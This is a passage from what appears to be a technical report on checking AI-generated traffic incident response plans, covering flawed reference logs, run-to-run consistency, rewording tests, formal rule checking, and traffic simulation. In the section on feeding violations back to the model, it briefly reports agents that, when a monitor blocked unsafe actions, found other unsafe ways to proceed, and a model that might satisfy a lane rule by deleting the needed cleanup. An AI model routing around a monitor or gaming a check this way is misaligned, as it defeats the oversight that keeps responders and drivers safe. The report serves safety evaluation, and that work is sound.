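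All scores on the Incident Response Benchmark may be misleading because they are based on logs of what people did, which may differ from what the incident needed. If the dispatcher forgot to send a tow truck, the reference has none, and the benchmark counts a tow truck in a model's plan as an unnecessary action. The highway patrol's log may also omit a sensible warning to drivers because the road agency gave it.

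The reference can be wrong in other ways too. For example, it calls for animal control to deal with what may have been a blanket. The study also mentions o3-mini, without giving a distance for it. This model chose "Evacuate or Secure" 92 times, the same number as the reference. That may be a coincidence, or o3-mini may have helped to prepare the reference. The study doesn't name the reference's source model.

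Logs are better evidence that an action was needed than that it wasn't. Someone who requested a tow truck probably had a reason, but a missing entry may only mean that nobody wrote the action down. The counts of missed actions are therefore more reliable than the counts of unnecessary ones. Vague items such as "Evacuate or Secure" still distort the counts of missed actions. Without that item, Grok 2 would have found 61 percent of the needed actions instead of 54 percent.

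A better reference would come from people who judge what each incident required. According to the Wisconsin study, a measure missing from the official plan may still be appropriate, because one project can have several good plans. Wu and colleagues addressed this by having three physicians independently rate each possible action from 1 to 9. A plan was expected to include actions rated 7 or higher (appropriate) and avoid those rated 3 or lower (inappropriate). Actions in between counted as neither, and the physicians could mark two actions as acceptable alternatives. Their ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5 percent of the actions judged appropriate or inappropriate.

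The work would be manageable for road incidents. Three experts rating 21 actions for 200 incidents would make 12,600 ratings, slightly fewer than the 12,747 that Wu and colleagues collected. The experts could start with actions on which several models' plans differ from the log in the same way, since those are either shared errors or faults in the reference. Later log entries, such as a second call for a heavier tow truck, can also be good evidence that the first response was inadequate. But the experts should rate the actions before they see those entries, because a dispatcher writing the plan could not have known what the crew would find later.

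## Consistency: does the same incident get the same plan?

An operator who submits the same crash report twice may get an ambulance in one plan and none in the other. If the driver is hurt, one of the plans is wrong, and the operator can see this without a reference plan. A consistency check looks for such differences. It covers three properties:

- The same report should lead to the same plan on repeated runs.
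- A change that doesn't matter, such as "lorry" for "truck," should leave the plan as it was.
- The instructions within one plan should not contradict each other.

Each property needs its own test because a system can have one without the others. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tested models that stand in for people in surveys. One of them, Scout, repeated its answers about 93 percent of the time, more often than humans did. But it gave contradictory answers to opposing personality statements about 21 percent of the time.

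### Repeated runs

A language model scores every possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones at random. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which a word's probability is proportional to exp(score/T) and T is a setting called the temperature. If one word scores a point higher than another, the model picks it 2.7 times as often at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as often at 0.5. An early choice can affect the rest of the plan, since one that begins with "minor collision" is unlikely to go on to request two ambulances.

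Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's answers fully consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where that setting was available. The results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. The tasks were customer service and general research, not emergency response.

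An agency can test a system's consistency by running each of a set of closed incidents several times, turning every plan into a list of actions, and counting the share of runs that include each action. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar count for whole tasks. If p is the share of runs that succeed, their consistency score for the task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score only 0.36. Five failures out of five also score 1, so a system that always fails gets a perfect score.

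A few runs can easily miss a rare fault. If a model leaves out the ambulance in one run out of ten, the chance that five runs all include it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The agency would need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the omission at least once. That many runs is practical in testing, but probably not during every live incident.

The order of the actions needs a separate comparison. Rabanser and colleagues found that models chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order much more. Suppose one plan is to close the lane, send an ambulance, send a tow truck and reopen the lane, and another is to take the same actions but reopen the lane before sending the tow truck. Comparing the lists of actions shows no difference. Comparing the sequences means counting the steps that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one plan into the other. Here that is two out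 of four, or a difference of 50 percent.

Repeated runs can also show that a model with an ordinary average score is inconsistent. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* tested several models on 54 cases in three rounds. GPT-5.1 had a middling average score but was by far the least repeatable, and its score on one case varied by 11 points out of 15. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, individual models changed their recommendation up to 40 percent of the time when given the same hospital case five times. Those cases had no single right answer, and doctors also disagree about them. A road agency should therefore expect more variation on a judgment call, such as whether to set up a detour, than on sending an ambulance to an injured driver.

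### Changing a detail that should not matter

A perturbation test changes a report in ways that should not affect the response, then checks whether the plan's actions change. For the crash on the northbound freeway, a tester could replace "truck" with "lorry," swap two sentences, write out a radio code in words or add that the caller was on her way to work.

The model also needs to be run several times on the original report, because otherwise random variation looks like a reaction to the new wording. If 8 out of 10 plans for the original report include an ambulance and 7 out of 10 for the altered report do, the difference is probably chance, whereas a drop to 2 out of 10 would mean the wording matters.

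Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They divided the models' accuracy on the paraphrases by their accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. Many models were sensitive to rewording, even though most coped well with technical faults such as a tool that failed to respond. This ratio can miss changes to individual plans. If a paraphrase corrects ten plans and spoils ten others, the accuracy stays the same and the ratio is 1, although twenty incidents got a different plan. An agency should therefore also count the plans that changed.

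Deciding which details don't matter can be hard. Changing "truck" to "vehicle" removes information the tow company needs, even though the change looks harmless. The color of a car has no bearing on whether to send an ambulance, but it helps the crew find the right car in a queue. Someone with experience of incidents should approve each altered report before the test.

A system that sent the same crew to every incident would pass any perturbation test. The agency therefore also needs pairs of reports that differ in a fact that should change the plan.

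### Contradictions inside one plan

A plan contradicts itself if it closes the right lane and has the message signs direct traffic into that lane. Contradictions are most likely between parts written for different people, because each part can make sense on its own. The police may read only the closure, and the operator may read only the text for the signs, so neither would notice the problem.

A program can look for contradictions by breaking the plan into single instructions and recording who does what, where and when. It then compares every pair that concerns the same lane, vehicle or person. A plan with 12 instructions has 66 pairs, too many for an operator to go through during an incident but easy for a program. Recording the times is essential because "close the right lane" and "open the right lane" conflict only if they apply at the same moment. Formal checks can test the order of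 steps more strictly.

Some contradictions can be detected only with outside knowledge. If a plan closes the I-81 ramp and sets a detour along 7th North Street, the program can't detect a conflict unless it has data showing that the detour uses the ramp. A language model can help find such conflicts, but it may miss the same ones as the model that wrote the plan.

The comparison should also include each plan's explanation. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined 132 cases in which models made mistakes while following a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer. A response plan with the same error might place the car in the northbound lanes in its explanation, then send the ambulance southbound in its instructions. Small models, which a control room might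 choose for their speed, accounted for 111 of the 132 cases.

### Two systems for Italian highways

*Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of advising the radio-room operators who handle highway incidents. The comparison uses records of past events from the highway company Autostrade per l'Italia.

In the system called Full LLM, the operator describes the event, and the system retrieves relevant passages from a 600-page manual and similar past events. GPT-4o mini, a language model, reads all this and recommends what to do. Both chance and the wording of the description can affect the recommendation.

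In the hybrid system, language models only translate. They turn the operator's words into a precise description of the incident, and later put the chosen action into ordinary language. An optimizer that has learned from the company's past records chooses the action. It chooses the same action whenever it gets the same precise description, so if two reports of the same incident lead to different actions, the first translation must have produced different descriptions.

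The optimizer searches for the action with the lowest t + P/n, where t is the time, n is how often operators took the action and P is a fixed penalty. Without the penalty, an action that someone took once, at an incident that happened to clear in five minutes, could look better than the standard response.

But the formula also favors quick and customary actions over rare ones that may be needed. Suppose P is 60 minutes. Sending a patrol, which took 15 minutes and was chosen by operators 300 times, scores 15 + 0.2, or 15.2. Calling a hazardous materials team, which took 45 minutes and was chosen three times, scores 45 + 20, or 65. The team is the right choice for a leaking tanker, but the formula doesn't include the harm the leak could do. Comparing only incidents with leaking tankers would help, although there may be so few that every action gets a large penalty.

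Clearance time is also a questionable measure of a plan because ambulances go to the worst crashes, which take longest to clear. The records can therefore make ambulances look like a cause of delay, and an optimizer trained on them might leave ambulances out of its plans to save time.

If a new event matches no past case exactly, the hybrid uses the nearest one. This works well for common events, such as a breakdown on a hard shoulder. But there is always a nearest case, even when nothing in the records is similar. The nearest match for a burning electric truck in a tunnel might be a diesel truck fire on an open road, with the same number of vehicles and blocked lanes. The hybrid would give the same plan every time, but that plan could be dangerous. A safer system would measure the distance to the nearest case and, beyond a set limit, alert the operator that the records contain no comparable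 event.

Cercola and colleagues tested the systems on 300 events in three categories. Each category had 50 events that were already in the system's data, which show whether it can reproduce what it was given, and 50 new ones, which show whether it can apply that information to other events. Fifty events is still a small sample for rare emergencies.

They scored the answers by how similar their wording was to the manual's, and also tested the systems on altered event descriptions. They conclude that both designs are promising but that the hybrid is more reliable and better suited to critical uses. This is plausible because the optimizer doesn't receive the operator's wording. The result supports giving the model fewer decisions to make. It is weaker evidence that the hybrid's actions were right, because that depends on how well similarity to the manual's wording measures correctness.

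### What a wording score misses

A simple wording score counts the words in two texts and calculates how closely the counts match, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure, called cosine similarity, gives the following results for four short instructions:

| Manual | Generated plan | Score | Same instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the right lane and send a tow truck | Close the left lane and send a tow truck | 0.89 | No |
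| Do not move the driver before the ambulance arrives | Move the driver before the ambulance arrives | 0.90 | No |
| Tow the car, then reopen the lane | Reopen the lane, then tow the car | 1.00 | No |
| Close the right lane and send a tow truck | Shut the right-hand lane and request a wrecker | 0.47 | Yes |

The only correct instruction gets by far the lowest score. The wrong lane and the missing "not" each change only one or two words, and the reversed order changes none. The score that Cercola and colleagues used also ignores order, so a plan could not have scored lower for reopening a lane too early.

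Newer measures use a neural network to compare meaning, and would probably rate "wrecker" and "tow truck" as similar. They can still give a high score to two sentences that differ only in "left" and "right," because both sentences are about closing a lane. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) applied such a measure to 20 exercise plans for each of six patients. The average similarity between plans for the same patient ranged from 0.879 to 0.939, which the study describes as generally high consistency. Two road plans with a similarity of 0.939 might differ only in style, or one might close the wrong lane.

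Wording scores can help find pairs of plans to check more closely, since a very low score often means that something has changed. A high score should not count as a pass. Before passing a pair, the agency has to compare the two plans' actions, lanes, directions and quantities one by one.

### How consistent newer models are

GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a rule for rearranging text. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

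The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family of four questions right, with four tries at each question. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that was right 97 percent of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all 16 answers right only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is higher because the models repeatedly get certain questions wrong. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

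Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed, and 58 percent of the questions include an image, so these results don't estimate how often a response plan would fail. The nine best models got 83 to 97 percent of text-only families fully right, compared with 64 to 89 percent of families with images. A control room that gives a model camera pictures should therefore test it on those separately from written logs.

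Models were often more consistent when they used more computation before answering. The extra computation raised the share of families that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got fully right from 35.3 to 67.6 percent. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the gain was large in mathematics and rule-following but only about three percentage points on vision tasks. In a control room, the extra computation may also delay the plan.

Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of new releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They tested models on longer tasks with many steps, which are closer to running an incident than answering a single question is. The newest models they tested date from mid-2026, so later models may do better.

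### Wrong every time

A model can give the same wrong answer on every run, and repeating the question then makes that answer look more trustworthy. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, measured this for telephone triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a caller needs care. They gave GPT-5.2 the same 50 written cases ten times and asked it to choose among five levels of urgency. It gave the same answer on all ten runs for 40 of the cases, but 12 of those 40 answers (30 percent) were wrong, usually because the model chose a level that was too urgent.

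Giving the model the relevant guideline raised the number of cases it got right on every run from 28 to 43. In the best system, the model answered all the guideline's questions about the case, and a fixed rule then chose the outcome for the most urgent question answered "yes." This system got 47 cases right on every run and had no case that it always got wrong. Like the Italian hybrid, it left the final decision to a rule. However, the company that owns the guidelines also wrote these cases to test them. On two outside sets of cases, which experts thought had too little detail, the system was right only 41 and 58 percent of the time.

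As models improve, repeated runs may expose a smaller share of the remaining errors. The figures from Kelly and colleagues make it possible to work out what four runs of the same question would show:

| Model | All four right | Some right, some wrong | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |

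Comparing the four runs always reveals the mixed cases, where some answers are right and others wrong, but it reveals the cases in the last column, where all four are wrong, only if the wrong answers differ from each other. The comparison would be a useful warning of errors for GPT-6 Luna, a small model. It would catch few errors for GPT-6.2 Astra, because that model is nearly always either right four times or wrong four times.

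Rewording a question can expose some of these repeated errors. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four variants, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. So if a model keeps misreading a crash report, a reworded version may produce a different plan and alert the operator. This doesn't always work, and switching models may not help either. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

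Neither method helps if the log is wrong. If it mistakenly puts the crash in the southbound lanes, the model will write plans for the southbound lanes, however often the operator reruns or rewords the log.

### When the runs disagree

A control room can run the model several times in parallel, so comparing the plans adds little delay. The operator should see a short list of the differences instead of all the full plans. Suppose five plans all close the right lane and send a tow truck, but only three send an ambulance. After the usual checks, the operator can go ahead with the actions that all five share, but has to decide separately whether to send an ambulance.

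If only some of the plans include an ambulance, the operator should send one and then find out why the plans differ, because a majority vote could drop an ambulance that is needed. Often the cause will be a fact missing from the report, such as whether the driver is hurt, which the operator can check by calling the unit at the scene. The operator then adds the answer to the record and generates a new plan.

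Operators can resolve some differences by checking a source instead of asking a question. If one plan gives an isolation distance of 100 meters and another gives 600, the operator should look up the substance in the guidebook, not pick a number in between. If the plans disagree about whether a stranded driver should get out, the operator needs to ask whether the driver can safely reach the barrier, and then read out the approved instruction. If nobody can settle the matter in time, the operator should use the agency's standing plan rather than generate new plans until two match, which would hide the uncertainty without resolving it.

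The amount of disagreement can also help decide which incidents need more attention. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a system that measures how similar a model's repeated answers are. With five runs and a threshold of 0.90, the system kept 49.4 percent of cases for automatic handling, and 98.9 percent of those were right. Ten runs raised the accuracy to 99.6 percent, with one error remaining, but kept only 46.3 percent of cases.

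A road agency would have to set its own threshold using closed incidents rather than adopt that one, because a threshold's effect depends on the software that compares the answers. At 0.85, changing that software raised the share of cases kept from 62.6 to 73.9 percent without making the kept answers more accurate. The agency would also have to count how many seriously wrong plans pass when all the runs agree.

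## Checking a plan against rules, resources and a simulation

A plan may send one tow truck to two crashes at once, even if ten runs of a model all produce that same plan. A program can find this kind of error by comparing the plan with a list of rules and available units, if the plan is precise enough to test.

### Turning sentences into steps

A program cannot test an instruction such as "clear the scene and reopen the road promptly" unless it is written as an action that specifies the conditions that must hold before it starts (preconditions), what it changes (effects), how long it takes, and which units it occupies.

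Suppose the crash on the northbound freeway has also torn open the truck's diesel tank, and fuel is running into the right lane. A language model's plan in this form might have six steps, timed in minutes from the patrol car's arrival.

| Step | Unit | Minutes | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the right lane | Patrol car | 0–2 | Patrol car at the scene | Lane closed |
| 2. Stop the leak | Fire engine | 2–8 | Lane closed | Leak stopped |
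| 3. Treat the driver and leave for the hospital | Ambulance | 8–20 | Leak stopped | Driver gone |
| 4. Tow the car | Tow truck | 20–30 | Driver gone | Car gone |
| 5. Clean up the fuel | Maintenance crew | 30–45 | Car gone | Road clean |
| 6. Reopen the right lane | Patrol car | 30–31 | Car gone | Lane open |

The model might write step 6 as "Once the car is gone, reopen the right lane while the maintenance crew finishes cleaning up," which sounds efficient.

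The checker starts with the facts at minute 0, when the tank is leaking and the driver is still in the car. It goes through the steps in time order, compares each step's preconditions with the current facts, and then updates the facts. All six steps pass, even step 6, because the car is gone by minute 30.

The checker then tests two rules that apply to the whole plan: no lane reopens while responders are in it, and no unit is in two places at once. For the rule about units, it compares the times of all steps that use the same unit. Only the patrol car has more than one step, and its steps, at minutes 0–2 and 30–31, don't overlap. For the lane rule, the checker looks for every moment when a lane changes from closed to open. This happens once, at minute 31, and the maintenance crew is in that lane from minute 30 to minute 45. The checker rejects the plan and lists the broken rule, the minute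 and the two steps that clash. Starting step 6 at minute 45 solves the problem.

Rules need careful wording. The rule "no responder is ever in an open lane" would make the checker also reject step 1, because an officer has to enter the open lane to put out the cones.

Checking for resource conflicts also requires data from the dispatch system. At every moment, the number of units of each type in use must not exceed the number available. If the maintenance crew is busy elsewhere until minute 40 and needs 15 minutes to drive over, it can't start before minute 55, and the lane can't reopen before minute 70. The check also has to cover all open incidents together, because two plans that each pass on their own can still need the same tow truck at the same time.

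Durations are guesses, so a plan should tie critical steps to events instead of the clock. If a lane is set to reopen at minute 45 but the cleanup takes an hour, traffic will enter the lane before it is clear. Reopening the lane when the maintenance crew reports it clear avoids this.

There are several ways to convert the model's sentences into such a table. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. It turned the facts into true-or-false variables, set their starting values, wrote out each action's preconditions and effects, and numbered the stages to keep the actions in order.

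Another way is to give the model a fixed list of actions to choose from. *LexiCon* (2025), a test of planning under constraints, does this. If a model departs from the required format, the program picks the listed action with the smallest edit distance, usually the number of letters to add, delete or change. That would be dangerous on a road. "Shut the right lane" is four edits from "open the right lane" and five from "close the right lane," so the program would open the lane. A safer program would reject any action that isn't on the list and ask the model again.

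### Checking every course of events

Going through a plan's steps once tests only one course of events, but a leak may not stop, or a driver may turn out to be trapped. A model checker is a program that tests the rules in every situation that could arise under the plan. Each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of situations, so ten facts allow up to 1,024 and thirty allow more than a billion.

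*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for plans written by language models. It found that existing systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, which should be enough for the response to an ordinary crash.

The rules are usually in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. It has four main symbols:

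| Symbol | Meaning | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Always | G(lane reopens → no responders in it) |
| F | At some point | F(driver in the hospital) |
| U | Until | (car not towed) U (leak stopped) |
| X | At the next step | G(fire breaks out → X crew withdraws) |

When a plan breaks a rule about something that must never happen, the checker produces a counterexample, the sequence of events leading to the violation. An operator can read the sequence and judge whether it could really happen.

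A plan also needs rules about what must happen, such as that the driver reaches the hospital, because an empty plan breaks no prohibition.

Robot experiments show the kind of error a model checker can find. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o mini wrote short programs for robots. An outdoor robot had to turn right at an intersection, under the rule that it must not drive on after detecting a pedestrian. One program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The checker found a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. A few trial runs could easily have missed this. A road plan can have the same gap if it tells an officer to check that a lane is empty and then reopen it ten minutes later without checking again.

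Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem for long plans made up of shorter ones. If every part satisfies a safety rule and no join between parts breaks it, the whole plan satisfies the rule. The condition about joins is essential because two plans that are each safe alone can be unsafe when one runs straight after the other. For example, a plan for treating a driver may end with paramedics in the lane, and a plan for restoring traffic may begin by reopening that lane.

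The theorem works for rules that relate one moment to the next, like the ones the researchers tested, but not for rules that depend on a total over the whole incident. If the county has one ambulance free, two parts of a plan that each send one ambulance both pass, and the join between them may pass too, even though the full plan needs two. An agency should therefore test resource rules on the complete plan.

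Programs that pass the checker can also serve as training material. Yang and colleagues trained the model further on 100 of them, and the share of new driving programs that satisfied the rules rose by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. On other robots and tasks, the average improvement was 30 percent. On the driving tasks, putting one good example in the prompt worked about as well as the training, and an agency could try that much more easily.

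### Letting users set the rules

Control room staff also need a way to enter rules without learning temporal logic. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for everyday planning that uses GPT-4 to do this. A rule translator extracts the rules from the user's request, matches them to templates such as "A before B," writes them in the checker's notation, and then translates them back into ordinary language. The user ticks the correct ones, and the system drops the rest.

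The user then sets how strict each rule is with a slider. A plan that breaks a hard rule fails, while one that breaks a soft rule passes with a warning. The model checker tests the plan and reports any violations to the user and the language model, which has up to three attempts to produce a valid plan.

Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as cooking several dishes for a party and escorting family members through a hospital one at a time. They also tried versions with parts removed. They rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Removing the rule translator made the system worse than removing any other part. Five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it.

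The ratings measure how good the plans seemed. Lee and colleagues don't report how many were correct, so the study supports showing users the rules but doesn't establish that the plans became safer.

The sliders are a poor fit for emergencies. The softer a rule is, the less likely VeriPlan is to include it in a given check, so a rule set to 50 percent may go untested. Four participants couldn't tell what the percentages did. One chose 70 percent for a hospital rule that nobody may travel without an escort, saying this was to "negotiate." An operator whose plan keeps failing could likewise loosen the rule about responders in open lanes. An agency should lock the rules that protect lives and offer sliders only for preferences, such as keeping a detour off residential streets.

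Sending violations back to the model also carries the risk that it will fix one problem by creating another. For example, a model told not to reopen the lane during the cleanup could delete the cleanup. The plan would then follow the lane rule, but cars would drive over diesel. Dantas and colleagues describe a test of systems that carry out customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the systems found other unsafe ways to proceed. This was a single study in a different field, but it is a good reason to repeat every check on each revised plan, including the check for missing actions.

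### When the translation is wrong

A formal check is reliable only if the formal version means the same as the original. If the conversion leaves out that the maintenance crew is working in the lane, the faulty plan for the diesel leak passes the check. Because the result looks like proof, an operator may trust that plan more than an unchecked one.

Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its output was well formed 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best model with further training reached 34.2 percent. These models are old, and the figures come from one benchmark.

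GPT-5 did far better when Ramani and colleagues asked it to convert plans for a model checker. The checker gave a usable verdict on 93 percent of the plans, and 95.9 percent of those verdicts were right. If the unusable translations count as failures, the method was right about 89 percent of the time. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6 percent of the time and took a third as long.

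When the formal method was wrong, it had usually rejected a good plan, and fewer than 1 percent of the plans it passed were invalid. But some translations passed without fully reflecting the original plan. So on simple plans, translation introduced more errors than the checker removed. The formal method still has the advantage of producing a counterexample that someone can inspect.

People make mistakes in formal rules too. One of the driving rules that Yang and colleagues used for training was presumably meant to prevent needless stops. As printed, it has an extra "not" and forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign when no car or pedestrian is there. This may be only a misprint, but a checker would enforce the rule as written. One of Lee and colleagues' templates turns a sentence about playing with the children after picking them up from school into a formula that requires both events but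 allows either order. If a rule to reopen a lane after the cleanup were translated the same way, it would accept a faulty plan that reopens the lane first.

Reading rules back to the user catches many misunderstandings. In VeriPlan, however, a language model also writes the back-translation, and it could produce the sentence the user expects even when the formula means something else. Other systems ask the user about ambiguous wording or break a long requirement into smaller ones. According to Dantas and colleagues, these methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them, and no study reports an error rate below 10 percent for open-ended subjects.

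Yang and colleagues avoid one of the translations. Their language model writes the plan as a program, and fixed rules convert the program for the checker. This conversion involves no guesswork, but it can't handle program structures that the rules don't cover.

A road agency can avoid the other translation by having experts write the rules once, in advance. They can test each rule on a correct plan and on copies with one deliberate error, such as a lane that reopens too early or a tow truck assigned to two places at once. If a faulty copy passes, they need to revise the rule.

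### Rules nobody wrote down

A plan passes if it breaks none of the stated rules. If a plan has the fire crew wash the diesel off the road into a storm drain, and no rule mentions drains, the checker won't flag this. Experienced people leave such rules out because they seem too obvious to write down, but a language model may not follow them.

Writing rules currently takes expert effort. Programs that extract rules from regulations or examples of good practice could help, but Dantas and colleagues describe this work as at an early stage. An agency can start with the rules in its incident manual and add one after every error found in a review or exercise. Some rules can be numerical, for example that the cordon must be at least as large as the isolation distance in the guidebook.

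The screen should list the rules the checker tested. The message "No conflict with 14 rules on lanes and units" is accurate, but an operator who reads "plan verified" could assume that the checker also covered the drain.

### Trying a diversion in a simulator

Some effects of a plan are hard to express as rules. For example, whether a detour will jam a junction depends on the time of day, the traffic signals and hundreds of drivers. A traffic simulator can estimate this by moving virtual cars along a digital road network, with each car following the one in front and obeying the signals.

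*Virtual Traffic Police* used a simulator to test how well a language model can adjust a conventional signal controller after an incident.

One of the controllers in the study compares the queues before and after the junction for each traffic movement, multiplies the difference by a weight that represents the lane's capacity, and gives green to the group of movements with the highest total. Suppose a crash has blocked the western approach, where the difference is 40 cars, and the difference on the northern approach is 15. With both weights at 1, the western approach gets green although nobody there can move. If the language model sets the western weight to zero, the northern approach gets green. In one example from the study, a model without reference cases lowered a blocked lane's weight only to 0.5. That weight would reduce the western total to 20, so the blocked approach would still get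 green.

A second language model then verifies the change with three tests:

- The estimated capacity must fall for a blocked lane and rise for one with priority.
- The adjustment must go in the right direction and suit the severity of the incident.
- The changed settings must belong to exactly the lanes that the incident affects.

The change fails if it fails any test, but the published algorithm has no step that stops a failed change from reaching the controller. It stores the verdict and the reasons for use in later incidents. The lane test is also limited, because a language model lists the affected lanes from its own reading of the report. A control room would need the verifier to block failed changes, and would need to get the list of lanes from another source.

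The researchers simulated an hour of morning traffic at one junction, with a crash blocking all lanes of one approach:

| Traffic and controller | Average delay, usual settings | Average delay, adjusted | Average queue, usual settings | Average queue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, queue-based | 306 s | 232 s | 338 m | 289 m |
| Heavy, forecast-based | 216 s | 185 s | 304 m | 274 m |
| Moderate, queue-based | 213 s | 178 s | 155 m | 133 m |
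| Moderate, forecast-based | 198 s | 166 s | 152 m | 128 m |

With access to a few similar past cases, the model made adjustments that cut the delay by 14 to 24 percent after the crash and by about 4 to 10 percent during roadwork. Without those cases, its adjustments sometimes increased the delay. During roadwork in moderate traffic, they raised the average delay under the forecast-based controller from 55 to as much as 60 seconds.

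The simulator also exposed a failure that could have injured pedestrians. Under the queue-based controller's usual settings, 30 percent of slow-walking elderly pedestrians finished crossing before their green light ended. That share fell to 16 percent when ChatGPT-4o adjusted the settings without step-by-step instructions or past cases, and rose to 98 percent with the full system.

The study ran all of these tests at a single simulated junction and gave the models a correct description of the incident. It used the simulator to evaluate the system beforehand, but a control room could also use one during an incident. The control room would simulate the road network several times with and without the proposed detour, varying when cars arrive, and reject the detour if it made delays worse. The results would depend on the accuracy of the road data. If a low bridge is missing from the data, for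 example, the simulation won't show that tall trucks can't use the detour.

### Why a simulator can't test a rescue

A traffic simulator can test a diversion because it models the roads, signals and cars that decide the outcome, and engineers can compare its queues with real traffic counts. It doesn't model an injured driver, a damaged battery or a crew cutting through a door. If someone enters 20 minutes for freeing the driver, the simulated rescue takes 20 minutes, whether or not the crew has the right tools.

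A simulator can estimate when an ambulance will arrive. In heavy traffic, the adjusted signals in *Virtual Traffic Police* cut the average delay of ambulances at the junction from 98 seconds to between 0 and 6 seconds when the system had encountered the situation before. These delay figures can't be used to judge whether an ambulance was the right unit to send or what the paramedics should do.

Judging a whole plan by simulated traffic could favor dangerous choices. The faulty plan for the diesel leak reopens the lane 14 minutes before the crew leaves, so it would produce shorter queues than the corrected plan. A fire engine that blocks a second lane to shield the crew would appear only as a cause of delay. An agency should therefore compare delays only among plans that already pass the safety rules.

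### Looking ahead to the end of the incident

A language model can also act as the simulator by predicting the result of each action. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* applies this method to computer security. It describes the state of an incident with six yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has contained the attack, removed the attacker and restored the services. Recovery is complete when all six answers are yes, and the recovery time is the number of actions needed to reach that state.

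The study defines a hallucinated action using J(s), the expected number of actions still needed in state s. An action is hallucinated if it leaves J unchanged on average. Restarting a server unrelated to the attack may be a real and well-described action, but it counts as hallucinated because it brings recovery no closer.

Nobody knows J during an attack, so the method estimates it. At each step, the language model proposes three actions. It simulates each action three times, repeatedly predicting the new state and choosing the next action until all six answers are yes. The system then picks the action with the shortest average path to recovery.

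The researchers tested the method on logs from 25 incidents. It needed an average of 13.5 steps to recover, compared with 16.2 for the best of three much larger models. Without the look-ahead, the average rose to 20.9. The step count is a score against a reference response, with a penalty for unnecessary work, rather than a measure of time in hours. The researchers advise that, in most cases, a person should validate the actions before they are carried out.

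They also proved a condition under which the method never picks a hallucinated action. At least one proposed action must be useful, and there must be enough simulated paths for a reliable average. The model's predictions must also satisfy

δ > 2η · J · (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest gain from any useful action, η is the total error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, and J and J′ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. Suppose both times are 10 steps and every useful action saves at least one step. Then η, which can be as large as 2, must be below 1/220, or about 0.005. Few models are likely to predict the course of an attack that accurately.

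A separate bound covers the chance that all N proposed actions are hallucinated. This chance is hᴺ if h is the share of hallucinated actions and the proposals are independent. Testers can estimate h from a sample of L actions, and the chance that the true value exceeds the estimate by ε or more is at most e^(−2ε²L). With the researchers' sample of 30 actions, the true rate could be up to 28 percentage points above the measured one at 99 percent confidence. If 3 of the 30 were hallucinated, h could be as high as 38 percent, and the chance that three proposals are all hallucinated could be about 5 percent.

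The assumption of independence is doubtful because a model often repeats its mistakes. Suppose it always fails on one incident in ten and never on the others. Then h is 10 percent and the formula gives a 0.1 percent chance that three proposals all fail, but the actual chance is 10 percent. In the experiment, the rate of hallucinated actions fell more slowly with extra proposals than the formula predicts. The researchers attributed this to using only three simulated paths per action, but repeated mistakes could also have contributed.

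The definition would need to change for road incidents. If recovery meant only that traffic was flowing again, sending an ambulance might not bring recovery closer and would then count as hallucinated. The list of questions would have to include whether the injured are in medical care, whether everyone is out of danger and whether the fuel is gone. Warning signs prevent another crash but don't complete any item on that list, so the predictions would also have to include the risk of a secondary crash.

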